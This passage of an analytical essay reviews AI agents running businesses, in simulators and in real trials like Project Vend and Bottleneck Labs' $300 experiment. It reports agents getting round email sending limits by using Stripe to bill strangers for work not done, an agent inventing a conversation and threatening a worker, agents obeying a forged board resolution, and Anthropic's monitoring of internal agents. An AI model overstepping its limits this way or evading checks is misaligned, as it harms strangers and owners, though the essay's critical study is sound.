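| EnterpriseArena | Consumer lender | 132 months | Five times the last year's revenue, plus cash, less a charge for using tools | 5 in most cases |
| CEO-Bench | Subscription software | 500 days | Cash on the last day | 3 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Vending machine | 1 year | Money balance at the end | 5 |
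| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online shops | 365 days | Bank balance plus money owed by the platform | 5 |
| MerchantBench | One online shop without stock | 365 days | Net assets after the last orders settle | 3 with each of two harnesses |

The newest of the papers dates from August 2026, so none of their scores covers a model released since then.

### Running out of money

The lender in EnterpriseArena starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. Each month the agent can close the books to get an up-to-date view of the lender's finances, request new equity or debt, or do nothing. New money takes one to six months to arrive. If cash falls below zero in any month, the run ends with a score of zero. As with the $100 firm's loan, the difficulty is that the agent has to ask for money while the lender still looks healthy.

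The first experiments in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* tested eleven models, and 16% of runs lasted the full eleven years. Two senior finance professionals also played, and both survived. Most of the failed runs ended between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy turned from good to bad. The professionals raised money early, while conditions were favourable, and their cash passed $150 million within about 20 months. Most of the agents had no comparable reserve when the downturn came. The revised version of the paper covers 23 models and four agent frameworks, and a similar share of runs, 15.4%, survived.

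Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, did best in the first experiments, surviving 80% of its runs. A model from the same family with about forty times as many parameters survived 20%, and GPT-5.4 survived none. Five runs per model is a very small sample, and a model with a 50% chance of surviving each run would survive at least four of five about 19% of the time. But larger models did not reliably do better in the revised version either.

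Online shops fail for a similar reason. A shop that buys mugs for $6, sells ten a day at $10 each and waits 20 days for customers' money has $1,200 tied up. If sales double, it needs another $1,200, equal to thirty days' profit at the old rate, before any of the extra income arrives, so it can go bankrupt because its sales grew.

In E-Commerce Bench, the agent starts with 100,000 yuan. The platform holds the revenue from each sale for nine days, and the agent then has to withdraw it. A run ends after ten consecutive mornings with an overdrawn bank account, which happened in ten of the 90 runs. Two of those, both by GPT-5.5, ended on day 17, so the agent had emptied its account in about a week, before any revenue had come in. Across all the runs, agents began 177 days with an overdrawn account. On 66 of those days, the missing money was already in the platform's wallet and the agent only had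 to withdraw it.

A large reserve prevents this, but it also limits growth. Three models kept at least ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh out of eighteen. The two biggest earners kept the smallest average reserves of the fourteen models that never went bankrupt. The trade-off was sharper in CEO-Bench, where the only three models that survived all their runs (Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6) each lost more than 60% of their starting money even in their best run.

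How much weight to give an agent's survival depends on whether someone can refill its account. A sponsor who can may reasonably prefer the agent that earns more on average. An agent in case 4 has no sponsor, so one bankruptcy ends it, and its survival rate matters more than its average profit.

### Best runs and typical runs

The start-up in CEO-Bench, NovaMind, starts with $1 million. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds product development and negotiates with large customers, using 34 tools and a database of company records. It can take as many steps as it likes in each simulated week. The simulator ends the run as soon as cash falls below zero.

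| Model | Bankrupt runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12,630,078 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11,313,982 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2,399,209 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,346 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,126 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $43,598 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,260 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 of 3 | – |

People tend to quote the last column, which makes an unreliable agent look better than it is. If each run has a probability *p* of making a profit, the probability that at least one of three runs does is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. For *p* = 1/3, that is 70%. GPT-5.6 Sol turned $1 million into $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Counting a bankruptcy as $0, its average is still about $3.8 million. That average might satisfy an investor who could fund twenty such companies, but an owner with only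 one would have good reason to worry about bankruptcy.

Chen and colleagues used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events, for all three runs, so the agent faced largely the same market each time. Most of the difference between $11.3 million and bankruptcy therefore probably came from the agent's own choices rather than bad luck in the market. However, a different seed might have produced a different ranking.

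Three successful runs don't show that an agent is reliable either, because one that goes bankrupt half the time will still avoid bankruptcy three times in a row one time in eight.

Averages can also mislead. GPT-5.5 averaged ¥702,000 in E-Commerce Bench, third of eighteen, but two of its five runs went bankrupt. If those ended with roughly nothing, the other three must have averaged about ¥1.2 million, so the overall average doesn't describe a typical run. Qwen3.7-Max never went bankrupt there, but its results ranged from ¥6,290 to ¥358,790. Results also depend on when a test stops. GPT-5.5's best completed run in CEO-Bench ended with $33,260, although the model had held $6.58 million partway through.

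Comparing profits between tests is also risky. The next table shows four models' final money as a multiple of their starting money. The CEO-Bench figures are from best runs, and the others are averages. The MerchantBench figures are for Hermes, the more elaborate of that test's two harnesses.

| Model | CEO-Bench | E-Commerce Bench | MerchantBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 | 14.3 | 17.6 |
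| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.4 | 1.7 | 19.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 8.0 |

Kimi K2.6 lost nearly everything in one simulated business and multiplied its money by eight in another, so whether an agent "can run a profitable business" depends a lot on how forgiving the business is. But GPT-5.6 Sol came first or second of the four in every column, so the top agents, at least, seem to have some general skill.

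### Fixed rules and people as yardsticks

Profit means little by itself, so most of these papers compare the agents with something else. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that uses no language model. It fixes NovaMind's prices and usage limits, concentrates its advertising and development money on a few customer groups, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. The program finished with $15.8 million, more than any agent in any run.

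This result overstates the agents' weakness, because the researchers chose the program's settings by trying combinations on the simulator and keeping the best one. In effect, the program had run NovaMind many times before, while each agent ran it once and had to find out which customers would pay. The result shows that a steady policy with the right numbers would have beaten every agent, so the agents could have earned much more, but it doesn't show that a simple rule would beat them at a company that nobody has simulated. Chen and colleagues also put a loose upper limit of $2.2 billion on what anyone could earn, but this assumes the best possible price for all 26 customer groups, and a competent manager without inside knowledge would presumably earn far less.

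MerchantBench has a fairer program, with rules that someone could write down on the first day. It checks the shop daily, removes products that are inactive or have supplier problems, and fills the gaps from a daily market report. It started with ¥2,000 in cash and a ¥1,000 deposit, and ended with an average of ¥24,480. Shi and colleagues tested eight models with two harnesses each. Ten of the sixteen combinations did better than the program, and the other six did worse. Because the program never misses a day and uses almost no judgement, I would read its result as a rough estimate of what persistence alone can earn.

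Three people with no experience of running an online shop averaged ¥217,610 in MerchantBench, while the best AI combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, averaged ¥59,460, or 27% of that. The people moved into more expensive products as their cash grew, and they changed what they sold to suit the season. Several models kept buying in much the same price range all year.

A baseline of two or three people shows that a task is possible, but not how well people in general would do. The two professionals in EnterpriseArena may also have had an advantage from knowing how the simulator tended to behave. They were probably the same two experts who had checked whether its finances were realistic, because the lengths of experience match. The $63,000 for Vending-Bench 2 is an even weaker human baseline, because it estimates what a strong strategy could earn and is not a score anyone achieved.

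### How agents lose track of a plan

The simplest failure is to stop managing. In EnterpriseArena, GPT-5.4 examined the lender only once, at the start. It reasoned from increasingly old figures for about two years, then did nothing month after month until the cash ran out. In total, 99% of its actions were to do nothing.

Qwen3.5-397B also failed, but it was busier, and anyone judging it by its activity would have thought it diligent. It kept calling forecasting and market tools but almost never closed the books, so it didn't check its optimistic opening plan against the company's records. Each new forecast reinforced the plan, and it put off raising money until the cash had nearly run out.

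Shi and colleagues found milder forms of both problems in MerchantBench, where the agent gets a chance to act every twelve simulated hours. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes used 62% of those chances in the first quarter of the year and 37% in the last. With the simpler harness the share fell from 68% to 23%, and the remaining activity shifted towards checking on suppliers and reacting to problems they caused. The agent had largely stopped looking for new products or changing prices. In one run Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, although it still had useful moves available, and took no action at 355 of the remaining 523 chances.

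Notes meant to prevent this kind of drift can also preserve a mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 adopted the false premise that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones, when each product in the simulator has its own demand. It kept acting on this premise, and its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the simulated year as ending on day 285, so on day 282 it stopped filling empty places in the shop, with 83 days still to go. It detected the error only when the simulation continued past day 285.

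Most agents also don't get better with practice. Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 cases where an agent bought the same item from the same honest supplier again. An agent that learned from experience would try to match or beat the lowest price it had already obtained. To test for this, the researchers compared each agent's prices in their actual order with random reshufflings of the same prices. For 16 of the 18 models, repeat purchases cost more relative to the best price so far in the actual order than in the reshuffled ones. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than chance. For 17 of the 18 models, dishonest suppliers also took a larger share of completed deals late in the year than early on.

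Fan and colleagues can't tell which of three causes is responsible. The harness deletes old prices, the agents rarely use their notes (about 2% of all tool calls), and the model itself doesn't change during a run. The first two seem fixable with better software. The third would be harder to fix, since the agent would have to improve by reasoning from its own records.

The same model would easily recognize most of these failures if somebody asked it the right question, and none of them are arithmetic errors. This fits the earlier finding from AllocBench, where models explained a sensible policy and then didn't follow it. It also means that even a hard planning test is a poor guide to how an agent will behave in the ninth month of a task.

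The simulators probably understate the problem because they keep prompting the agent. After Kimi K2.6 gave up, it was prompted 523 more times, and each prompt gave it a chance to reconsider. An agent running a real shop would get no such prompts unless someone had set up a schedule, and whether it would act without one is a separate question.

### What the better runs have in common

Chen and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with three weaker models on a few measures of behaviour.

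- **Finding hidden facts.** Each customer group responds best to one advertising channel, and the agent has to discover which from its sales records. The two stronger models put more than 20% of each group's advertising money into its best channel, which is what random guessing would achieve. The three weaker ones put in less than that.
- **Forecasting.** Each week the agent had to predict its cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, when most of the models were still in business, the stronger models' errors were much smaller.
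- **Planning for alternatives.** The stronger models used the word "if" more often in their notes, and the notes contained plans for different outcomes.

The models also differed in how much of their development money they aimed at particular customer groups. The share was 88% for Fable 5, 51% for Opus 4.8, 25% for Qwen 3.7 Max, 19% for GLM 5.1 and 11% for Grok 4.20.

I think the forecasting result is the most useful of these because it concerns something an evaluator could check in the first month of a trial. Counting uses of "if" is a weak measure, since a model can write conditional sentences without acting on them. These results are all correlations across a handful of models, and better models presumably do many things better.

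Length is only part of what makes NovaMind hard. In a version that lasted 50 days, every model the researchers tried finished below its starting cash. They take this as a sign that models are weak even over short periods, though a company that must pay for development and advertising before it has customers might lose money in 50 days however well it was run. When they removed the simulated competitor, which keeps raising customers' expectations, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So a low score on CEO-Bench may reflect trouble adapting to a changing market as much as trouble sticking to a plan.

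The harness can matter as much as the model. Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on a minimal harness that clears the agent's history each week and keeps only a file of notes. When they switched Fable 5 to Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol to Codex, both commercial harnesses, the agents took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect that the built-in instructions suit software engineering rather than management. In MerchantBench, final assets were on average 53% higher with Hermes, a harness that adds planning, memory and code tools, than with the basic loop. Qwen3.7-Max nearly tripled its result with Hermes, while Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse.

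More reasoning doesn't reliably improve scores. GLM 5.2 averaged ¥301,000 in E-Commerce Bench on its "high" reasoning setting and ¥115,000 on "max". A poor score is limited evidence about a model because a different harness or setting might have produced a much better one. A good score is more informative if the agent's method would also work outside the simulator.

### Where a simulator can mislead

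An agent can sometimes earn a good score by exploiting the simulator. In the Vending-Bench tests, language models play the suppliers. Chen and colleagues object that such a supplier can reward an agent for making promises it could never keep, and Fan and colleagues also think these suppliers can be manipulated. Both groups were promoting rival tests, but the objection is sound, because a talkative agent could get a discount that no real wholesaler would give, and that discount would raise a score meant to measure business skill.

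Fan and colleagues prevent sweet-talking by letting fixed rules decide every price and acceptance, with a language model only putting the decisions into words. But fixed rules create distortions of their own. GPT-5.6 Sol sent 18% of its purchasing money to fraudulent suppliers, ranking 16th of 18 for avoiding fraud, yet it earned more than any other model. The fraud did it little harm because the simulated fraudsters either charge prices within the honest range or deliver most of the goods. Claude Opus 4.7 sent them only 0.12% and finished in the middle on earnings. If real fraudsters took the money and delivered nothing, the ranking might be quite different.

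The scoring date also distorts the results. NovaMind's score is its cash on day 500, so an agent does well if it stops investing and lets the company run down. Opus 4.8 had no customers left partway through its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. This is a legitimate way to maximise cash by a fixed date, but it is weaker evidence that an agent could keep a company going. Fable 5's best run is stronger evidence of that, since it still had paying customers in the final week.

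Alibaba helped make both benchmarks and also makes some of the models they test. Its Qwen team led the work on *E-Commerce Bench* and presented it as a demonstration in the launch post for Qwen3.8-Max, whose preview version came first among open models. Alibaba researchers also worked on MerchantBench, where a Qwen model had the highest average. Both simulators draw on data from Alibaba's own marketplaces, and its models may have learned more about those markets than other models have. Outright favouritism seems unlikely, since American models took the top four places in E-Commerce Bench. Both teams have released their code, which lets others check the results but could let future models train on the same simulated year.

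Like the planning tests, the simulators are limited because their designers supply the agent's options. Chen and colleagues reduce NovaMind's product to a single quality number because they found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing it. They also leave out fundraising, security and legal compliance. None of these tests includes a supplier who refuses to deal with a machine, though an agent running a shop with real money might meet one.

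## Reading the trials with real budgets

Since early 2025, three organisations have put AI agents in charge of small businesses with real money, where suppliers can refuse to deal with a machine and customers can try to cheat it. In every trial, people kept some of the decisions and repaired the results of others, so the titles press reports give the agents, such as owner, boss and chief executive, are a poor guide to what resources an agent could commit by itself.

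### Project Vend

The oldest of these trials began in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which built Vending-Bench, set up a shop there with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed it. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces part of its instructions in *Project Vend*. Claudius was told that it owned a vending machine, that it should earn a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

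According to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on this first phase, Claudius chose what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge, and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff did the physical work and also played the wholesaler, though nobody told Claudius this. The email tool Claudius used for orders couldn't send real emails, so every purchase went through a person. But prices, discounts and gifts could take effect on Claudius's decision alone.

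Claudius lost money mainly through its pricing. The shop's value fell most steeply after Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, which employees had started requesting as a joke, and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. With that discount, an item bought for $8 and priced at $10 sells for $7.50, a loss of fifty cents. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The simulated shops show the same gap between stating a policy and following it.

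Claudius also made stranger errors. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. At the end of March 2025 it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but thought better tools and instructions would fix many of the failures.

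The second phase tested that view. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that Claudius received newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), a customer database, a browser for checking prices, and an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost. The business grew to three cities and rarely had a losing week. Anthropic still withheld any means of payment, so that Claudius would always check with a human before buying. For purchases, Claudius, the best-known AI shopkeeper, therefore belongs to case 1, where the agent proposes and a human commits.

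Anthropic also put a second agent, Seymour Cash, over Claudius as chief executive. Seymour set sales targets and told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions and to sell nothing at a margin below 50%. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Replacing discounts with refunds is a bad trade, since a full refund gives back the whole price and a 25% discount gives up only a quarter of it.

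Seymour's bookkeeping was also unreliable. One of its messages put the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights Seymour and Claudius chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business started making money despite its chief executive, and notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and so had much the same blind spots. This weakens the case for replacing human approval with approval by another agent, at least if both agents run on the same model.

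Anthropic credits much of the improvement to making Claudius follow a simple procedure, which required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. This is plausible, but newer models and better tools arrived at the same time, so the trial can't isolate the procedure's effect. By then, Anthropic's employees, who were the customers, had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

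The remaining failures would have been expensive in a bigger business. An engineer proposed that the shop lock in a January price for onions, and the agents agreed on terms of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides later settling the difference from the market price. At a market price of $0.80, the shop would have owed only $60, but a US law of 1958 bans this kind of contract. Both agents were ready to go ahead and stopped only because another employee happened to know the law.

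Anthropic then gave the system to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom as a harsher test. According to a passage from the newspaper that users quoted on Hacker News, the agents received an official-looking document in which a board suspended Seymour's power to approve anything. Seymour discussed it with Claudius and accepted it, and everything in the machine became free. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco* recounts that the journalists also talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5. The test was harder than running a normal vending machine, because ordinary customers don't forge board resolutions, but an agent with a larger budget would attract people with more reason to try.

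### A shop and a café

Andon Labs went further in 2026 and opened two businesses to the public. The first, Andon Market, is a shop in San Francisco that sells books, games, candles and art prints. An agent called Luna manages it. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna was given $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves.

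People made the longest commitment, the lease, before Luna started. Andon Labs signed it and then let the agent do "whatever it wanted" with the space, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna did commit the business to wages when it advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. But Fortune (2026) reports that their legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and Luna its owner, but Andon Labs holds the lease and the employment contracts, so it would have to honour them if the shop failed.

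Luna mixed up the staff schedules and placed some large, unnecessary orders in the first two weeks. It also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders reasonably thought unlikely. Spread over the 36 months of the lease, $100,000 comes to about $2,800 a month, which wouldn't cover two full-time wages in San Francisco, let alone rent. Unless sales pick up quickly, Andon Labs, as the sponsor, will have to decide whether to add money or close the shop.

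The second business is a café in Stockholm that opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. According to an Associated Press story relayed by Financial Radars, Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the operational details itself, and ask for any new tools it needed. Mona, the lead agent, hires the staff and manages the inventory, while human baristas make the coffee. To hire a barista, it advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made an offer. Other agents under it handle purchasing, messages and deliveries. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune that the arrangement has no human decision-makers.

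Mona's purchases would have gone badly without the baristas. In the first week of stocktaking, it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes both episodes from Andon Labs' own account. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak, who keeps a display of the oddest purchases, told AFP that ordering "isn't really her strong suit" (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). A planning test with a fixed list of options would not reveal this kind of error, which comes from not knowing what a particular kitchen can do.

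By May the café had taken in more than $5,700, Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026) reported. Less than $5,000 remained of an original budget of just over $21,000. These figures may make the café look worse than it is, because much of the money went on one-time setup costs, as Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* notes. Even so, sales over roughly four weeks averaged only about $200 a day, before any costs. Whether the café can last depends on the monthly gap between sales and recurring costs, which these figures don't show. If that gap were $1,000, the remaining money would last about five months, and if it were $2,500, about two.

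According to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026), the shop was still trading under Luna on 24 June 2026. The shop's website lists it as open but is undated. The latest public accounts for judging Mona's goal of making a profit at the café are from May, so neither business is yet evidence that an agent can keep a shop going on its own takings. They are evidence that an agent can choose employees and stock in the real world with the owner's money, and that other people will take its offers seriously. Both are examples of case 2, with a sponsor whose commitments go well beyond the budget it gave the agent.

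### Seven models with $300 each

Luna and Mona each began with premises and a type of business. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the agents had to find a business for themselves. Each of the seven models got a computer with no restrictions on its use, a bank account with $300, an email address, a browser and a Stripe account for charging customers. The prompt told them to make as much money as they could, "starting now", and they had 72 hours to do it.

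Together the agents made no revenue, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. They sent 2,797 emails, and their advertisements and websites attracted eleven genuine visitors, none of whom became a user. Nearly all the agents chose to sleep most of the time, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. They left about 83% of their money unspent. Agents in the simulators usually fail by running out of cash or losing track of their plan, but these agents still had plenty of cash and had not made anything that people wanted to buy.

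The worst conduct came from Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. It built a service that checks public software projects for faults, then emailed free, unrequested reports to the projects' owners. When its email provider limited its sending, it bought a subscription to a second provider, which soon blocked it. It then found that Stripe automatically emails invoices to customers without such a limit, and used it to send strangers 50 invoices for work it had not done. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totaled $12,350. In its recorded reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was legitimate selling. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers and advertised a CV-rewriting service to them. It then got around its own email limit in the same way, billing strangers for another $81.

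Bottleneck Labs halted both runs when it learned of the complaints, and it voided every invoice. Some recipients might otherwise have paid, so this probably kept revenue at zero. If they had paid, the trial would have recorded the agent as profitable. A revenue figure therefore needs to come with a description of what the customers received.

On the recorded mandate, the invoices belong in case 2 rather than case 3, because the prompt set a goal and almost no limits for the agent to exceed. Hardly any owner would have approved them, though. The subscription to the second email provider is a better example of an allocation, since the agent found an obstacle, worked out what would remove it and paid for the subscription without asking anyone.

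The trial is a weak measure of business ability. Each model had one run, three days is very little time to find a first customer, and there was no comparison group of people with the same $300, many of whom would also have earned nothing. The trial is more informative about what models do when they meet an obstacle while following a broad instruction. Two of the seven models, from different companies, independently used a billing system to send advertisements.

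### Computing power inside AI companies

AI agents used inside the companies that build them have the largest budgets within reach. A large training run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, so a company that let its agents decide which experiments to run would give them control of far more resources than a café has.

In September 2026 Anthropic published relevant figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure, the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most, and each has an equivalent in the mug shop.

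| Level | What the AI does | In the mug shop |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | The owner does all the work |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | The agent compares suppliers while the owner directs each step |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a human supervises | The owner writes "restock the kitchenware" and supervises the order |
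| AL5, "autonomous" | Finds a problem, decides what work it needs, then builds, tests and introduces a solution with no human involved | The agent notices that mugs have stopped selling and changes the stock |

Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none reached AL5. News reports overstated what "leads" meant. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* uses "drives" instead, and TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* says the models do 26% of the work autonomously, which sounds like AL5.

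The figure is rough. Anthropic sampled 20% of activity each week in July, and a Claude-based agent sorted 15,000 tasks, TecnoAndroid reports, so Claude helped measure its own contribution. Anthropic acknowledges that risk, and that companies have no standard method for such measurements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The evidence came from Slack messages and other written records. A researcher who spends a morning deciding that an experiment isn't worth running may leave no record, in which case the index would overstate the AI's share.

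Even a perfect version of the index would not show who allocates the computing power, for three reasons.

The levels describe how much of the work the AI does, not its authority to commit resources. An experiment at AL4 is case 1 if a supervisor approves it before it starts, and case 2 if the agent starts it and the supervisor reads the results.

AI's share of the work can also differ greatly from its share of the resources. Suppose a company runs 99 small experiments that each use one unit of computing power, and one training run that uses 901 units. If AI leads 26 of the small experiments, it leads 26% of the tasks and controls at most 2.6% of the computing power. If it leads the training run and 25 small experiments, it still leads 26% of the tasks, but those tasks use 92.6% of the computing power.

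Finally, the index combines different kinds of work. Epoch's list of research tasks has six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. An agent could lead most of the building and running while people made all the decisions about what to build. Anthropic's figures on computing power don't show who chose the work either, because they record only its purpose. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research.

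OpenAI has been more explicit about that choice. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI adds that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to step in. Anthropic takes a similar position. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, in June the company described a future in which AI does most of the work while people keep control of the direction, and said it was on that path.

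So the two companies' statements are compatible. People choose the research priorities, and agents do a growing share of the work within them, presumably including many small decisions about computing power. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028. A system that chose its own line of research and got the processors for it would be a much larger step than an increase from 26% to 50%.

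At Anthropic's scale, people can't approve each of those small decisions. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of the month's more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. A second system reviewed past activity and flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reached a human. Supervisors also see their own agents' work. But the monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour, so it probably wouldn't catch an agent that wasted a week of computing power on a foolish experiment.

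An outside review by METR broadly supports the companies' accounts of who is in charge. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Human researchers remain in control, and much of the recent acceleration comes from them using AI as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

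Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other companies go faster.

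Armed forces are also trying out agents that draft plans for committing troops, ships and fuel. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose the company Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project to give military planners AI agents that help draft and test plans. Ordinarily, staff officers prepare several courses of action and a commander approves one, so an agent that drafts them belongs to case 1. But approval can become a formality. If an agent produces a detailed supply plan in ten minutes and the staff have an hour to check what used to take them a week, the commander who signs the plan is responsible for it, but the signature doesn't show that anyone examined it. The CSIS brief's question about what a system can initiate by itself therefore matters for supporting steps too. An agent that could reorder fuel or move spare parts within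 standing limits would be in case 2, even if every operation still needed a commander's order.

### A checklist for such reports

Four questions will place most reports of this kind, whatever title the agent has.

1. **Who set the goal?** In all the business trials a person did, usually in a sentence or two. It is worth finding the exact wording, because a vague goal can make conduct look like overreach when nobody had set a limit. An agent that picks its own products has chosen means to somebody else's goal.

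2. **Who could veto a commitment, and when?** A veto before payment makes the arrangement case 1, and a review afterwards makes it case 2. It also matters whether the veto is part of the system or a matter of luck. When someone reported thefts from the fridge in Project Vend, Claudius tried to hire the employee who had reported them as a security guard, at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. No control in the system had stopped it.

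3. **Who repaired the mistakes?** A useful report counts the interventions and says what would have happened without them. Profit over a period with fifty rescues is a result for the agent and its rescuers together. Some repairs are legal ones. If a customer got food poisoning at the Stockholm café, it would be unclear who was responsible, according to experts whose warning The Washington Times (2026) summarises. An agent can't go to court or compensate anyone except with its sponsor's money.

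4. **Who paid?** The agent's budget may leave out the largest costs. Anthropic's account of Project Vend reports profits without mentioning any charge for running the models or for the staff who stocked the shelves. The seven agents at Bottleneck Labs spent about $360 from their bank accounts, while the company paid around $2,800 to run the models. That is about $400 per agent over three days, so an average agent that had to pay the bill itself would have used up its $300 on the third day, even if it had bought nothing else.

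## Checking whether a system could pay for and hold its own resources

In case 4 an agent has no sponsor, so it must pay for its own model from its earnings. It also needs somewhere to keep the money and suppliers who will accept it. Earning money and holding it are separate abilities. A trading program may earn a great deal but hold nothing because its profits go straight to its owner's account. An agent may also hold a lot of money without ever earning any.

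### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues set the threshold at the point where expected revenue covers five kinds of cost:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

Here *R* is the agent's revenue over a chosen period, such as a day, and E[*R*] is the average of *R* over everything that might happen in that period. The costs cover the same period.

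- **Inference** is the charge for running the model.
- **Tools** are the outside services that the agent calls, such as a search engine.
- **Cloud** is the rent for the computers and storage that the agent runs on.
- **Transactions** are the fees for moving money. Qu and colleagues have cryptocurrency fees in mind, but a card processor's cut belongs here too.
- **Retries** are the calls wasted on failures and repeated attempts.

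The trial by Bottleneck Labs, in which seven agents with $300 each tried to start businesses, supplies real figures for most of these. Running the models cost around $2,800 over 72 hours:

$2,800 ÷ (7 × 72) ≈ $5.56 per agent-hour, or about $133 per agent per day.

This covers both inference and retries, since the model provider charges for wasted calls too. The agents' remaining expenses, about $360 in total, add roughly $17 a day each. These figures exclude cloud costs because the company lent every agent a computer. So each agent needed to earn about $150 a day, but none found a paying customer.

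Even $133 a day is probably low for an agent that is active most of the day, because these agents spent most of the trial asleep. If an agent was awake a third of the time and sleeping cost nothing, each working hour cost nearly $17, so working around the clock would have cost about $400 a day.

### Falling token prices

The seven agents used 274 million input tokens and 7.2 million output tokens, or 38 tokens read for every one written. That ratio is typical of a harness that resends much of the earlier record to the model at every step. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives the list price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same text would cost $2,480, or $118 per agent per day, with input making up 88% of the total. This estimate is rough because the trial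 used seven models with different prices and providers often discount repeated text, but it suggests that an agent could save more by rereading less than by writing less.

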